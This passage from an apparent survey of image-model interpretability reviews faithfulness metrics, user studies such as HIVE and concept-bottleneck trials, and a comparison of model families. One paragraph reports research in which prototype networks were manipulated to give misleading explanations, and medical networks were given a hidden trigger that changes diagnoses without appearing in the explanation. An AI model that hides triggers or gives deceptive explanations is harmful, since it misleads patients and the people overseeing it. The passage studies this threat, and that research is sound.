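- Infidelity is the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², where I is a change to the input x and φ lists the importance that the explanation gives to each part. If the explanation implies that removing a bird's head will lower the score by 0.3, but it falls by only 0.1, the squared error is 0.04. Lower is better.
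- Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the highlighted parts remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the highlighted parts are missing. Higher is better.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cardinal a score of 0.9. One explanation highlights the head and another highlights the wing:

| Highlighted part | Score with only this part | Score without this part | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
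|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Wing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The head is the better explanation by sufficiency because it carries more evidence on its own. The wing is better by comprehensiveness because the rest of the bird makes up for a missing head more easily than for a missing wing. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of measure has to depend on what the explanation is for, such as giving the main reasons for a refusal of credit, which American lenders must state in a notice.

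Deleting part of a photograph also produces a picture unlike any in the training set, so the model's response may be a poor guide to how it handles normal photographs. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), this is a basic weakness of such tests. The survey cites an experiment by Poppi and colleagues in which Fake-CAM, a clearly wrong heatmap, outscored leading methods on existing measures.

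Systems that are interpretable by design have an advantage here, because their explanations are part of the calculation. *B-cosification* (2024), which converts trained networks to the B-cos form with a fraction of the training that new ones need, describes the resulting explanations as "faithful by design". *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a sufficiency test on the CUB bird dataset in which the model kept its full accuracy of 76.46% using only the five most influential concepts for each image. Those five scores therefore carry nearly all the evidence, but the test does not show that a score named "red belly" measures red bellies.

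*Deep Prototype Learning* recommends several tests for prototypes. One checks whether hiding the highlighted region lowers the prototype's similarity score, another whether removing the prototype changes the prediction, and another whether clinicians make better decisions with the explanation. A system can pass one test and fail the others.

### HIVE: telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) carried out the first tests with people on several systems that are interpretable by design. They ran 19 studies with 950 participants, 50 in each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most participants knew little about machine learning.

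The researchers compared Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on photographs of birds. Grad-CAM is post-hoc, and the other three are interpretable by design. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image and shows the evidence for each class as a heatmap. ProtoTree arranges comparisons like ProtoPNet's in a decision tree.

In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in the first task and 25% in the second. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

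| Method | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Correct choice of four, model right | Correct choice of four, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not given |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not given |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. They believed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the difference was only 5 percentage points with Grad-CAM and 3 with ProtoTree, compared with about 20 with ProtoPNet and 18 with BagNet. Two of the three built-in explanations therefore gave participants some help in spotting mistakes. Grad-CAM was the most useful method for choosing among four classes when the model was right, but people using it did little better than guessing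 when the model was wrong.

BagNet's results are the most discouraging for the idea that simple decision rules make a model easy to understand. BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so participants could identify its prediction by finding the strongest of four heatmaps. They chose correctly only 50.4% of the time when the prediction was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, because the heatmaps looked too similar.

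ProtoTree's decision tree contained 511 tests, with up to ten on the way to a decision, which overwhelmed people in a pilot study. Kim and colleagues therefore asked participants to make only the last two choices. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple practice tree correctly, so they understood how trees work. But their ratings of how alike two patches looked barely correlated with the model's similarity scores (0.06). The researchers found no significant agreement for ProtoPNet either.

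On average, participants would still have switched to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9 points for a high-risk one. Many alternatives that keep backpropagation lose less accuracy than this. But the same participants often failed to spot errors even with the explanations they wanted to keep, so their preference is weak evidence that the explanations are worth the lost accuracy.

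*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE grouped the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, so participants did not follow the network's own process. It also argues that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. These criticisms are fair, but Kim and colleagues had removed details because people struggled with them in pilot studies. A full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, scores and weights. Even the shortened version took longer to assess than Grad-CAM. A more complete display would be more faithful but probably harder to use.

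### Later tests with users

Users can correct the concepts a concept bottleneck model predicts, but HIVE did not test this. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. People decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed in one study, and whether an email was fraudulent in the other. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right. The bottleneck had only six concepts, such as "striped chest".

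| Help from the model | Accuracy on sparrows | Accuracy on emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 76% |
| Predicted class | 79% | 81% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 82% | 83% |
| Predicted class and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

On the sparrow task, people did significantly better with concepts than with no help, but not significantly better than with the predicted class alone. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding these participants raised accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the class alone, although people who chose to interact may have been more motivated. Participants changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right, so they generally used the corrections as intended.

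The conditions were favourable because Bogani and colleagues picked photographs in which all six features were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. A bottleneck with 112 attributes and noisy labels would be harder to use. On the emails, whose concepts were more subjective, changing the concepts did not improve accuracy. But when the model was wrong, people who could see but not change its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

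Results with specialists are less encouraging. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. The participants worked first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with its prototype explanations as well. *Deep Prototype Learning* describes this as the only such study of prototype explanations with clinicians.

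The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's predictions. Adding explanations lowered it to 14.3, a change small enough to be due to chance. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying it every time. Some made larger errors with explanations than without them, and neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Explanations slightly raised participants' confidence without significantly changing how appropriately they relied on the model.

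The evidence for other methods is thinner. *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototype explanations to trained networks, found that users had trouble identifying wrong predictions. In *B-cos LM* (2025), five people rated B-cos explanations of 50 text classifications as easier to understand than those from three post-hoc methods. These ratings don't show whether people would notice errors, and the results may not carry over to images. *Tell me why* (2025) checked 50 images for each prototype of a system built on a large vision model. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fitted a single category, such as "breast" or "beak". This is a good sign for naming prototypes, but the paper says a more complex user study would be needed to judge their value in a clinic.

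Built-in explanations can also mislead. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) altered prototype networks so that they identified birds by comparing them with parts of cars. The most accurate network still classified 85.7% of the birds correctly, down from 87.2%. Some of the comparisons looked reasonable, such as an orange bird matched with an orange car. In medical networks, they also planted a hidden trigger that changed the diagnosis without appearing in the explanation. They consider concept bottlenecks with labelled attributes harder to manipulate in these ways. Prototype explanations are therefore poor protection against a supplier with something to hide, the situation where Rudin's case for built-in explanations seemed most persuasive.

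### The families compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the methods and the experiments, because no study has tested all these families with the same users.

| Family | Transparency of learning | Transparency of the model | Transparency of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | Low: each weight depends on a random start and on the other weights | Low to partial: people can label some neurons afterwards | Low: heatmaps show where evidence lies, not how the network uses it |
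| Green learning | High for the filters, low for the boosted trees | Low: later filters have formulas but no names | Low: an image can pass through thousands of tests |
| ReduNet without backpropagation | High: a formula gives every weight | Partial: layers have a stated purpose, but their directions have no names | Low: the class emerges from many small shifts |
| CRATE and ToST | Low: backpropagation sets the weights | Partial: the layers have a purpose, which CRATE's attention meets only loosely | Low: attention maps leave out most of the calculation |
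| Local learning rules | Partial: updates are local, but starting weights are random | Low: most units have no known meaning | Low: layer scores are visible, but not the reasons for them |
| Tsetlin machines | Partial: counters follow short rules but depend on chance and on other clauses | Partial: each clause is readable, but there are too many | Partial: users can list the clauses that voted, often thousands |
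| Evolved image programs | Low: steps survive because they score well | High for one short program, low for a hundred combined | High for one short program: every step produces an image |
| Code written by language models | Low: nobody can say why the model proposed a feature | Partial: the code is readable but very long | Low: hundreds of trees vote |
| Prototype systems | Low for the features, higher for prototypes chosen by clustering | Low: the measure of similarity is opaque | Partial: users see what matched, but not in what respect |
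| Concept bottlenecks | Low for the features, partial for attributes with assigned meanings | Partial: one layer has names | Partial to high: users can check and change attributes, which may leak |
| B-cos networks | Low: backpropagation sets the weights | Low: units have no names | Partial: pixel contributions add up exactly, but the concept is missing |

The two families with high ratings for learning have low ratings for decisions. The highest ratings for decisions go to a system produced by random search and one that usually keeps backpropagation. Changing the learning process can therefore help people understand how a model learns, but it does not necessarily help them understand the finished model.

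### A known origin or a known meaning

Suppose a hospital has two systems for reading X-rays. In the first, a formula derives every filter from the training images, but nobody can say what the later filters detect. This is an idealised version of green learning, without its boosted trees. The second is an ordinary neural network whose neurons researchers labelled after training. Both systems have learned to rely on a mark that one clinic prints on its images.

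An engineer can say why each filter in the first system exists, but those reasons don't reveal that the system relies on the mark. In the second system, nobody can say why a weight is 0.3 rather than 0.2. But if one neuron is labelled "printed mark", an engineer can test the label by switching the neuron off and checking whether the predictions change.

Such labels are useful only if people can understand the features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this with 377 participants and six vision transformers. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features, then showed people images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps of where it was active. Some participants had to click where the feature would be active in a new image. Others described it in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For the clicks, chance corresponds to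 a score of 50:

| Network | Training | Score for location | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | image labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| ViT-Base | image labels | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | 71.0 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images without labels | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |

People could locate features of ordinary networks far better than chance, so opaque training doesn't make features impossible to understand. But participants were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately. Researchers therefore have to test feature labels by experiment, as the 2026 studies of neurons in language models did, rather than trust labels that sound right.

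These results also matter for alternatives built on frozen features. Many prototype and concept systems use CLIP or DINOv2, which were among the four networks trained without class labels. All four were less interpretable than the ViT-Base of similar size, so a system with a readable last layer may use features that are harder to understand than those of an older network. Features confined to a small area of the image were easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues found no significant link between interpretability and accuracy, but with only six networks they could have missed a moderate one.

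The first system could have labels too. Kao and colleagues, for example, worked out what one late filter in their heart system detects, much as a researcher would label a neuron. Knowing where the weights come from doesn't by itself provide such a label. Tested labels are more useful than a formula for every weight to someone who has to predict or correct the system's behaviour.

A third option is to imitate the network with a simple model. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) turns a vision transformer's decision about one class into a scorecard. For "school bus", an image earns points for areas such as window rows, yellow panels and wheels, and needs five to pass. One bus earned 14 points and an ambulance earned 2. Across 20 random ImageNet classes, the cards matched the network's decisions 98.4% of the time, with accepted and rejected images weighted equally. On the five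 classes most similar to the target, the match fell to 85% for school buses and 67% for beagles, where guessing would give 50%. Tredowicz and colleagues don't claim to have recovered the network's own mechanism. The cards are easy to follow but least reliable in close cases, where people are most likely to want an explanation.

### Which needs each kind serves

Some users may not need an explanation. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts on AI tests for cancer, who considered accuracy and reliable performance in new settings essential but explainability only recommended. When users do need an explanation, the best choice depends on what they intend to do with it.

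For auditors who want to know how a system came from its data, the most useful kind of transparency is a known origin. They can recompute green learning's filters and compare them with the ones in use. A company can also make a standard network's training repeatable by recording every random choice, but this does not explain how the training produced the network. In green learning, the first filters depend only on sums over image patches, so an auditor can subtract one clinic's images from the sums and calculate exactly how those filters change, although the later stages would still need refitting. An auditor who wants to know whether the system works equally well for different groups of patients should test its predictions, which requires neither kind of transparency.

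For debugging, names are more useful than origins, because an engineer needs to find the part responsible for an error and change it. Labelled neurons, prototypes and attributes all offer places to look. Donnelly and colleagues had people search for planted faults in a ProtoPNet with 1,509 prototypes, offering a bonus for removing all the faults within 30 minutes. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants marked concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. People can find only visible faults this way, so they would miss the compression traces that misled Hoffmann and colleagues' prototype networks.

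Someone contesting a decision needs reasons that could be proven false, and a way to change the decision if they are. Lipton derived these two requirements from European rules on automated decisions. Neither of the hospital's systems meets them well. A patient cannot dispute the energy of a filter, and a label on one neuron describes only a small part of a decision that may involve thousands of neurons. A concept bottleneck comes closest, because a doctor can correct a wrong attribute and recalculate the result, provided the attribute's score measures what its name suggests. Innani and colleagues write that contesting a decision also depends on the workflow. A pathologist must be able to override the system, record the disagreement and trigger a review, which a hospital can arrange even for a black box.

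Scientists may want either kind, depending on their subject. A formula for every weight is valuable to someone studying how learning works or which patterns are common in images, while someone studying hearts or tumours needs features that correspond to something in the body. Innani and colleagues distinguish whether a feature influences the prediction from whether it makes sense to an expert. In a diagnosis, a feature that influences the prediction but makes no sense to an expert is a warning sign. In research, it could be an unknown symptom, and Lipton advises treating it as a hypothesis and testing it experimentally.
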